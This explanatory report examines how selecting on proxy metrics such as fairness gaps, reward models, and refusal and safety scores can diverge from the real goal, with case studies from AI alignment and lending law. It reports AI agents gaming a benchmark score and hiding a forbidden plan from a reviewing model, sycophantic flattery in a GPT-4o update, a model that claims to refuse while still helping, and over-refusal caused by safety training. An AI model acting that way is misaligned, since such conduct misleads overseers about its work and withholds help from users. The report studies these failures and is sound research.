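For thick-tailed errors, the paper's rule of thumb is that a developer should not be more selective than the top 49% of candidates when the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from approximations for small errors and do not apply to every distribution. In one of the paper's power-law examples, the harm began only at about the top one in four million.

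The worst case arises when the size of the errors depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected value of the goal can then fall without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal. Selection favors the region with the most extreme errors, which may contain the worst models. Fairness gaps have this weakness because models that have learned nothing have the most misleading scores and are also the least useful.

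El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation program whose only hyperparameter is its step size. The user's tastes drift toward what the program shows, and the metric underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the step size with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best one available scored 56,539. Selection alone, by random search over one hyperparameter, led to a very poor choice. The simulation is too simple to show how often that happens with real models.

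### The same proxy under selection and under training

Gao and colleagues directly compared selecting on a proxy with training on it. Their proxy was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score at every point.

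For selection, they used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the proxy picks one. For training, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy score of its responses. They measured how far each method moved the model's outputs from their original distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score fitted

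$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and beyond twice that distance the result is worse than not selecting at all. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

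Best-of-$n$ moves the outputs slowly, since its KL divergence from the original model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. This is 3.6 for 100 samples and 10 for 60,000, so each further unit of KL takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the outputs as long as training continues. But it also needs a larger KL to reach the same gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the methods.

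When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked similar. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, then reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-$n$. This is evidence that training on a proxy is not always worse than selecting on it. It suggests that much of selection's safety comes from applying less optimization pressure, an advantage a developer can lose by selecting among enough candidates.

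Best-of-$n$ only roughly approximates hyperparameter search. It makes a new choice for every prompt, while a search over 100 configurations makes one choice for all inputs and so has fewer ways to exploit the proxy. The gold score is itself a model's output, and Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for reinforcement learning.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reports that the rise and fall under training occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough, and recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

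### From random search to AI agents

Selection pressure on a metric grows with the number of candidates, how much the search reuses earlier scores, and how much of the training process it can change. Four methods can plausibly be ordered by these factors, from weakest to strongest pressure.

1. **Random search** is closest to resampling, although choosing the maximum of a large number of runs can still select a model with a large error.
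2. **Bayesian optimization** will train more models in a region that scores well because of a flaw in the metric. In a search that scored only the fairness gap, that region would be the most strongly regularized models.
3. **Population-based training** passes any quirk that earned a model a high score on to its copies, and later rounds select among them again. Dushatskiy and colleagues' fairness experiments went further, because they trained and selected on the same gap.
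4. **AI agents** that design training changes can write new data, alter the loss function and read the results of earlier attempts. They can also reason about how the metric works, which lets them find flaws that a numerical search would reach only by chance.

No study has compared all four on one scale, and the order assumes similar search budgets. A random search over a million configurations could put more optimization pressure on the metric than a Bayesian search over fifty.

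Developers accept the extra pressure because it produces better scores. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. On tests for political bias, for agreeing with users regardless of the truth, and for one kind of attack on the model's safeguards, the agent beat methods that did not adapt to earlier results.

An agent's mistakes may also be harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to notice. If reviewers reject every error they see, only the errors they miss remain. The paper concerns research that people find hard to judge, so the problem should be smaller when a benchmark scores the result, unless the benchmark misses the same errors.

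### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest test of agents in this role comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 train smaller models to behave better. They studied ten failures separately, including deception, bias and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents could see each other's results.

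Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that a method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents' objective was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method's shares are 90% on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% and the geometric mean is 43%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

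A second check rejected methods that made the model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval of its score on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. This limit is loose. On a 200-question test where the untrained model gets half right, accuracy would have to fall by about 14 points for a method to fail, assuming ordinary confidence intervals.

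The agents knew the names of the benchmarks that produced their score, but never saw the test examples. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark entirely. The table shows four of the ten sets.

| Failure | Benchmarks in the agents' score | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | HarmBench and two attack sets from JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
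| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection and two parts of Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | two measures from the MACHIAVELLI text games, and InstrumentalEval | other MACHIAVELLI games |

They picked the leading method with the best held-out score and ran the final test on it with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and questions the target over several turns. The held-out benchmark therefore served as a validation set for that last choice, and Petri served as the test set. They also used the selected methods to retrain larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

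The best methods closed 26% of the distance for telling users what they want to hear and 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Under Petri, the selected methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. Even after extensive selection on these metrics, the methods therefore still made real gains on related tests. However, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that measured the same mechanism in new material, so a method that reduced lying under pressure did not also have to reduce lying on instruction.

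The number and variety of metrics mattered a great deal. When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on it. The method generalized to InjecAgent, where it closed 69.4%, but not to the two parts of Tensor Trust, where it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. Three other teams each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark. Their winners' average change on the three benchmarks they had not seen was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of these benchmarks, the methods that closed the most distance were rejected for exceeding a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

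Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard did better in an audit. They ranked all the methods that passed the capability check and made some progress, then used Petri to audit four methods for each of two failures. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
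| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking brought nearly all the improvement. On deception, the top method was no better than the middle one, and the difference was well within the uncertainty. This resembles the early part of a Goodhart curve, where the metric keeps rising while the goal levels off, but there is no clear decline in the goal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have reached their limit, that such small models may not be able to get much safer, or that returns may be slowing, but four methods per failure are too few to tell.

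A monitor found agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, agents resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise the score, which is selection on noise. Others wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Only one of these attempts reached the top three, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. Anthropic says the monitor probably caught most cases because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, and that this might not hold for future models. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents cheated in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and the company concluded that the main bottleneck was finding metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting.

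In the last experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the distance in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agents optimized Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on the smaller models.

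Similar runs on two larger open models also optimized Petri, and Chen and colleagues had to add further checks. One was for coherence, because a judge rates gibberish as harmless and a broken model would look safe. This is a real-world example of the rare large error described earlier.

The study shows that broad objectives, capability limits and hidden tests can preserve some of a metric's value under strong selection. It does not show that selecting on a metric is safer than training on it, because no group of agents trained directly on the benchmarks. The agents' method also fell between selection and training, since they used the scores to choose the data and loss functions for gradient descent.

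### Comparing the two at equal scores

To compare selection and training directly, researchers would start from one model and one proxy, and judge the results with a more expensive measure of the goal that none of the procedures could use. For language models, this measure could be a panel of people who question each model at length. For fairness, it could be each group's error rates on records whose labels investigators had corrected by hand. The researchers would spend the same compute on each of five procedures: random search that accepts the first model above a threshold, random search that takes the maximum, Bayesian optimization, agents that design training changes, and gradient descent on the proxy. They would repeat each procedure many times at several budgets, with and without the proxy in the training loss.

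The most important comparison would be how well selected and trained models do on the goal when their proxy scores are equal. If the selected models did better, selection would be safer in itself. If the curves of goal against proxy score coincided, as they roughly did for Gao and colleagues, selection would be safer only because it applies less pressure, and a long enough search would remove that advantage. The researchers should also measure how well the proxy separates good models from bad ones after each procedure, and how often models from different training ideas fail together. Those two numbers would show whether the 50% in the original argument is realistic.

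## Do refusal and safety scores make language models safer?

Few companies train a language model from scratch. Most fine-tune a model that its developer has already trained to decline harmful requests, which means training it further on their own examples. A company can search for a learning rate and other fine-tuning hyperparameters that keep the unsafe-response rate low. Anthropic's automated researchers made real safety gains by selecting on benchmarks, but they changed the training data and the loss functions. The evidence on ordinary hyperparameters comes from smaller studies.

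### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can raise the unsafe-response rate even when none of the training examples is harmful. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) scored models' answers in 11 categories of harm before and after training on ordinary instructions, and harmfulness rose in several of them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

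One possible reason fine-tuning makes models less safe is that refusals are more fragile than other skills. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a model's weights. As the noise grew, the refusals disappeared, while the model's score for following instructions fell only slowly. Fine-tuning also moves the weights, and models whose weights had moved further tended to give more unsafe answers. If this fragility is the main cause, smaller and steadier training steps should help.

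*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead compares the directions of the weight updates that improve the task and those that preserve safety, and finds that they conflict. If the cosine between the two directions is −0.2, a step of length 1 toward the task undoes a step of length 0.2 toward safety. A lower learning rate shortens each step, but the model then needs more steps to learn the same amount.

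A third explanation is the fine-tuning data. A model trained to be safe also declines some harmless requests because they sound harmful. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on such requests with helpful answers teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse, and this sometimes carries over to harmful requests. A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal would probably collect this kind of data, so a search should score refusal rates on both harmless and harmful requests, even if the developer cares about only one.

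The damage fine-tuning does to safety may be reversible. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning seems to shift safety behavior to less influential parts of the model without erasing it, and proposes a way to restore it afterward. This resembles the case for fixing fairness and calibration after the hyperparameter search.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning has to make models less safe. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, write that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety" and derive theoretical limits on the trade-off. Kim and colleagues blame poor training settings, and Goel and colleagues blame training objectives that treat risky and harmless examples alike. Kim's and Goel's groups could be right about much of the damage even if those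 limits hold, since a company may be far from the best achievable trade-off.

### Tuning the learning rate, batch size and gradient steps

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model, on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They varied four settings:

- the learning rate;
- the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each gradient;
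- gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before changing the weights once;
- the number of passes through the data.

They trained the slower configurations for more passes, so that a low unsafe-response rate would not just mean that the model had learned little. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers to general instructions on a scale of 1 to 10. They measured safety with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of stock refusals.

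Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation reduced unsafe answers at similar usefulness. On Dolly, the best configuration lowered the unsafe-response rate from 15.96% (83 requests) to 4.62% (24 requests), and the MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89. The paper's headline figure of "approximately 5%" refers to this result. On Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions, the unsafe-response rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

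The table shows how far the improvement on AdvBench extended to other tests, in percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly. WildJailbreak contains prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, along with harmless prompts that resemble them.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, AdvBench | 15.96 | 4.62 | 2.50 |
| Unsafe answers, SafetyInstruct | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
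| Toxic text, RealToxicityPrompts | 5.66 | 6.37 | 3.07 |
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 57.50 | 48.85 | 37.25 |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 80.48 | 74.76 | 80.00 |

Tuning removed 71% of the unsafe answers on AdvBench but only 15% on WildJailbreak, where almost half the attempts still succeeded. The tuned model also answered fewer harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on two other small models. Tuning lowered the rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18% for Phi-3-3B, but the share of harmless prompts they answered fell by about 9 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Part of the safety gain therefore came from the models refusing more prompts, whether harmful or not.

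The size of the gain also depends on how safety is scored. A judge model rated the same Dolly models from 1 (safest) to 5, and tuning lowered the average from 1.594 to 1.338. That is 43% of the distance to the safest score, while the phrase-matching rate fell by 71%. Kim and colleagues do not describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the best configuration, so these figures may also be somewhat optimistic.

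Weight averaging did better than tuning. During training, the program keeps a running average $\bar\theta_t$ of the model's weights $\theta_t$:

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\eta=0.25$, the unsafe-response rate on Dolly was 2.70% in the main comparison (2.50% in the comparison above), and the MT-Bench score was 4.33. Raising $\eta$ to 0.4 reduced the rate to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29. Averaging requires no extra safety data, and only $\eta$ has to be chosen, whereas a grid search requires many training runs.

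Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit to the average retaining knowledge from the original model. But in their formula, the original weights' share after $t$ steps is $\eta^t$, which for $\eta=0.25$ is less than one in a million after ten steps. The benefit must come from something else, perhaps a difference between the formula and the code. Even $\eta=0.01$, which is almost no averaging, lowered the rate from 15.96% to 10.19%, so differences between runs may also be large.

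The choice of data mattered more than any of these settings. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another ordinary instruction dataset, it gave no unsafe answers on AdvBench and scored higher on MT-Bench than after ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly. With 50,000 examples, the rate of unsafe answers was 0.19%. Some harmless examples can also do far more damage than others. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 100 unusual examples selected from Dolly. Its average harmfulness was then 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 after training on 100 random examples. A company that tunes the learning rate on a bad dataset could therefore miss a larger improvement from changing the data.

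### How much depends on the learning rate

Kim and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the unsafe-response rate rose early and stayed high however long they trained. At a lower learning rate, further training reduced the unsafe-response rate from 15.56% to 8.56%, while usefulness stayed similar or improved. 5 × 10⁻⁵ is not a universal limit, because the size of a training step also depends on the batch size, the model and the optimizer.

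This interaction may explain some contradictions in earlier work. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes one study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five passes through the data, and another in which it tended to rise with more passes. According to the paper, researchers usually run each experiment once, with fixed settings, because of the cost. Both results could be correct if the two studies used different effective step sizes.

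The learning rate can also determine which safety method looks best. *AsFT* (2025) compares its own method, which restricts the directions in which the weights can move, with two methods that add safety examples to the training data. The data-based methods worked well only in a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose rapidly outside it. A comparison at a single learning rate could therefore favor a method that does worse at another. This is a good reason to tune each method before comparing them, as Perrone and colleagues did for fairness.

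Developers can also use a safety score during training instead of using it to choose settings. Goel and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the original model and strengthen it whenever a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 indicates risk:

$$\beta_t=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

The task loss has weight $1-\beta_t$ and the penalty has weight $\beta_t$. The safety score comes from a judge model or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model answers. When five models were trained on deliberately harmful examples, their average harmfulness score across five benchmarks (lower is safer) was 0.629 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.089 with an earlier constrained method and 0.065 with the new one. The earlier method therefore achieved most of the reduction without the adaptive score. The new method also carries the risks of training on a proxy.

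### A sweep that also scored over-refusal

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught a version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests. The model had been trained to follow instructions but had received no safety training. They first ran a sweep to find good settings for training on 1,200 examples of harmful requests paired with safe responses.

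The sweep covered all 108 combinations of six learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, one to three passes through the data, and six batch sizes from 1 to 32 per GPU on eight GPUs. Li and colleagues scored every combination for unsafe responses on the SALAD-Bench and S-Eval benchmarks, using a classifier built for each. They also scored 60 of the combinations for over-refusal on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

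The other 48 configurations include every run at the two highest learning rates, so the sweep cannot show whether fast training causes more over-refusal. It also cannot rule out that one of those runs had the best balance of the two rates.

To rank the 60 configurations, Li and colleagues combined the two rates into one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2RP}{R+P},\qquad R=1-\text{unsafe-response rate},\qquad P=1-\text{over-refusal rate}$$

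They call $R$ recall and $P$ precision, although precision normally means the share of refused requests that were harmful. The formula usefully gives a score of zero to a model that refuses everything ($R=1$, $P=0$), whereas a plain average would give it 0.5.

The configuration with the highest score used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 1 per GPU and two passes over the training data. That learning rate and batch size are the lowest in the sweep, so better settings may lie outside its range. The configuration's lead may also be noise, because Li and colleagues report that the 60 configurations performed consistently well and the composite score is uncertain by about 2 points. That uncertainty comes from measuring over-refusal on 250 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points at an over-refusal rate of 30%.

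The composite score also assigns a weight to each kind of mistake. The table shows results from the paper's main experiment, which trained the same model on three different datasets. Each rate is an average over several benchmarks.

| Training data | Unsafe responses | Over-refusals | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' set, 2,400 examples | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 |
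| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 examples | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 |

The small set had lower rates of unsafe responses and over-refusal than WildJailbreak. TRIDENT-Edge produced fewer than half as many unsafe responses as the small set, but more over-refusal. Near the small set's result, the formula gives one percentage point of over-refusal the same weight as about 1.75 points of unsafe responses. A developer who considered a point of unsafe responses worse than nine points of over-refusal would choose TRIDENT-Edge. Li and colleagues write, when discussing how to select training data, that missed risks are worse than redundant ones.

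### From the sweep to the final model

Li and colleagues used the winning configuration to compare five ways of choosing 1,200 training examples. They justified this choice partly by saying it "clearly highlights the differences in the data". This reason is questionable because settings that magnify the differences between methods can favor the proposed method. SALAD-Bench and S-Eval guided the sweep and were also the main tests in this comparison.

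The final models used a different configuration, with a learning rate ten times as high and a batch size of 4 per GPU. Li and colleagues chose it on separate validation data, which they also used to find the best mix of safety examples and harmless examples that sound dangerous. They tried 15 mixes and scored each on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Three mixes were on the Pareto front:

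| Safety examples | Harmless examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 30 of 2,000 | 5 of 500 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 22 of 2,000 | 7 of 500 |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 21 of 2,000 | 8 of 500 |

They chose the middle one, which differs from the last by one unsafe response and one refusal. Noise of this size could easily change which mixes are on the front.

The larger problem was over-refusal on the test benchmarks. The chosen mix had an over-refusal rate of 1.4% on validation prompts, but the final model refused 27.7% of harmless prompts on average across five other benchmarks, and 52% on the hardest. The gap is more likely to come from using the same procedure to write the validation prompts and the harmless training examples than from a possible difference in learning rate between the two measurements. More validation prompts of that kind would have made the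 1.4% estimate more precise, but no better at predicting refusals on other benchmarks.

The study still gives good evidence that the objective should include both the unsafe-response rate and the over-refusal rate. When the 2,400 examples were all harmful requests with safe replies, the unsafe-response rate was 2.1% but the over-refusal rate was 56.5%. When they were all harmless examples, the rates were 27.4% and 18.1%. With a mix of the two, the rates were 4.4% and 27.7%.

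### What phrase matching and judges miss

Li and colleagues counted over-refusals in the sweep by matching replies against a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This was faster and cheaper than asking a judge model, and they had chosen training examples whose replies often begin with such phrases. The list also contains "I must", "As an AI" and "no.", so a helpful reply that begins "No. You don't need a permit" could count as a refusal. A reply that changes the subject without using a listed phrase would count as an answer.

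Phrase matching can also make an unsafe model look safe. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reply to a request for help with a fake banking website. The model first says it cannot provide instructions, then outlines how such a site is built. A phrase matcher would count this as a refusal. A search that selected on this score could favor settings under which the model says it refuses but still helps.

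Judge models read the whole reply, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* warns that different judges may label the same text differently and that the uncertainty of safety benchmarks is unknown. In their final tests, Li and colleagues used classifiers to detect unsafe responses and a general language model to judge over-refusals. The over-refusal rates from these tests are therefore not comparable with those from the sweep, although both used XSTest.

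Refusal loss avoids generating a reply at all. For a request $x$, a program computes how unlikely the model is to answer with one fixed refusal sentence $r$:

$$\mathcal L(r\mid x)=-\log P(r\mid x)$$

Wang and colleagues measure refusal by the model's loss on the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." A low loss means the model is likely to say exactly this. The score takes little enough compute to use in a large search, but it depends on wording. Suppose one model refuses 95% of the time in varied words and uses this sentence in only 5% of its replies, so its refusal loss is about 3.0. Another model refuses only 40% of the time but always with this sentence, so its loss is 0.92 and it appears more likely to refuse.

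Wang and colleagues call refusal likelihood "only a proxy for behavioral discrepancy", meaning the gap between a model's initial response to a request and the response it is trained to give. They therefore check it by generating replies and counting refusals. Even those counts did not predict later safety well. Across nine sets of harmless training data, the share of requests that the model refused before training had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with its unsafe-response rate afterward. The model initially refused 91% of the requests in one set and 94% in another, but it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on the first set and 5% after training on the second. They ran each case once, so small differences mean little, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

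An average safety score can also improve while a model becomes much less safe on a few prompts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering each of 1,000 harmful prompts unsafely. After fine-tuning, the chance falls to 1% for 990 prompts and rises to 80% for the other ten. The average improves from 2% to about 1.8%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten prompts will usually succeed. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of such regressions during fine-tuning instead of the average safety loss, and reports better task performance and fewer regressions than weighted methods. A hyperparameter search could use the same limit by comparing each prompt's result before and after training.

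### Searches over deployed systems

Hyperparameters also exist outside training. A deployed system may look up passages in a company's documents and pass them to a language model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its developer chooses the model, the length and number of passages, and decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, searched over such choices to optimize cost, response time, safety and alignment together. They used two tasks, answering questions about financial documents and about medical ones. The search tried 20 configurations spread evenly over the options, then switched to a version of expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) that allows for noisy scores. Scores are noisy because the same system can give different replies to the same question. This method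 reached a larger hypervolume than a version that ignores noise, and both clearly beat simpler methods.

"Safety" in this study means a low risk of hallucination. The scoring method splits each reply into claims and checks whether the retrieved passages support them, so a system that accurately repeated dangerous instructions from a document would get a perfect safety score. "Alignment" means how useful, detailed and unambiguous a reply is. Neither score measures unsafe responses or over-refusals. Barker and colleagues mention LlamaGuard as an open-source alternative for evaluating safety, but it detects harmful content, so switching to it would change what the search optimizes.

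Barker and colleagues' use of test data also makes the results look better than a developer should expect. They wrote separate training and test questions and used only the training scores to guide the search. But they also scored every configuration on the test questions, computed a new Pareto front from those scores and chose the final configuration from it. Feurer and colleagues call this the optimistic front. Barker and colleagues do caution that the best configuration for one task may not suit another.

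*Syftr* applies a similar search to RAG systems and AI agents but optimizes only accuracy and cost. It found systems on average nine times cheaper than the most accurate ones while keeping most of their accuracy. A developer who also wanted safety would have to add a score for it, because otherwise the search could choose a cheaper model that answers more harmful requests.

SafeTune comes closer to a safety search. d'Aloisio and colleagues tuned five decoding settings and chose among three system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The first objective was to minimize the share of replies that a judge model classified as harmful, meaning unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. The second was to maximize relevance, the similarity between the request and the reply as measured by another model. They included it to discourage flat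 refusals, which scored low.

D'Aloisio and colleagues used NSGA-II to search for better configurations of Qwen3.5 0.8B, which had given harmful replies 46.7% of the time in a preliminary test of four small models. They ran separate searches for two harmful requests and repeated each search ten times. Each search covered 15 generations of 20 configurations, with five replies per configuration, or about 1,500 replies in total. On both requests, the chosen configurations gave significantly less harmful and more relevant replies than the default.

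These results are weak evidence of how the configurations would handle new requests, because the search optimized and evaluated each configuration on the same request. Luck probably also contributed. If a configuration gives a harmful reply 30% of the time, all five of its replies will be harmless about 17% of the time. Among 300 such configurations, about 50 would look perfectly safe. The default model had no similar chance to benefit from luck.

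The repetition penalty had the most influence, and the best configurations always set it below 1, which encourages repetition. A reply that repeats the words of the request may score as more relevant without being more helpful, so the search may have exploited the similarity measure. d'Aloisio and colleagues leave checking the replies qualitatively to future work. They also tested no harmless requests, so they cannot show whether the settings made the model less useful in ordinary conversation.

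### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A hyperparameter search cannot protect against a failure that none of its scores measure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

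According to that account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The company later called the launch the wrong decision and said it would add such an evaluation.

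Refusal and unsafe-response scores would probably not have caught the problem either, because the users were not asking for help with anything harmful. The testers noticed it because they could report a concern that no metric covered. Researchers have since built benchmarks for sycophancy, but Anthropic's automated researchers made less progress on it than on any of the other nine failures they worked on.

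Frontier developers publish safety scores for finished models, but none appears to have published refusal or safety scores for each configuration in a hyperparameter sweep of its flagship models. The nearest public example is Anthropic's experiment with agents on an early version of Opus 4.8. Developers may well run such sweeps internally. Outsiders cannot tell how many configurations a developer tried or which scores it used to choose among them, so they cannot judge how much selection went into a published safety score.

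## Who sets the trade-off, and what lending shows

When a hyperparameter search scores a second property, such as fairness, someone must choose the metric, its limit or weight, and the configuration to deploy. Language model developers make these choices in private, but US laws let courts and government examiners ask lenders for their reasons, so lending offers the best record of who decides and how.

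### Disparate impact and the less discriminatory alternative

Two US laws matter most here. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing decisions. Both prohibit disparate treatment, which means deciding by a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Courts and regulators have also read them to prohibit disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than another without enough justification. A disparate impact case has three steps, as Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*:

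1. The plaintiff shows that a policy has unequal effects, for example that a lender's model approves a smaller share of Black applicants.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

The law compares selection rates, so it largely determines which metric to use: the statistical parity gap, which measures the difference in those rates. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can close this gap by approving unqualified people. The LDA test partly answers this objection, because an alternative that approves many future defaulters would not serve the lender's business need.

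An LDA search reverses FairBO's constrained search. The lender limits the extra error and minimizes the gap:

$$\min_\lambda\ \mathrm{gap}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{error}(\lambda)\le \mathrm{error}(\lambda_0)+\epsilon$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the original configuration and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, so whoever sets $\epsilon$ decides how much extra error to accept for a smaller gap. Among the five configurations compared at the start, A had the lowest error, 0.10, and a gap of 0.20. With a tolerance of zero, the lender keeps A. With a tolerance of one or two percentage points, it switches to B, and the gap falls to 0.09. With four points, it can choose D, which has a gap of 0.03.

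The law sets no number for $\epsilon$. Some courts in employment cases have required an "equally effective" alternative, while the agency that enforces employment discrimination law has suggested "comparably effective". The housing department rejected the stricter wording for housing. Guidance on credit has used several versions, including "approximately equally effective". Regulators have disagreed about cost too. In 2020, the housing department stressed that firms need not accept materially greater costs, and in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs something.

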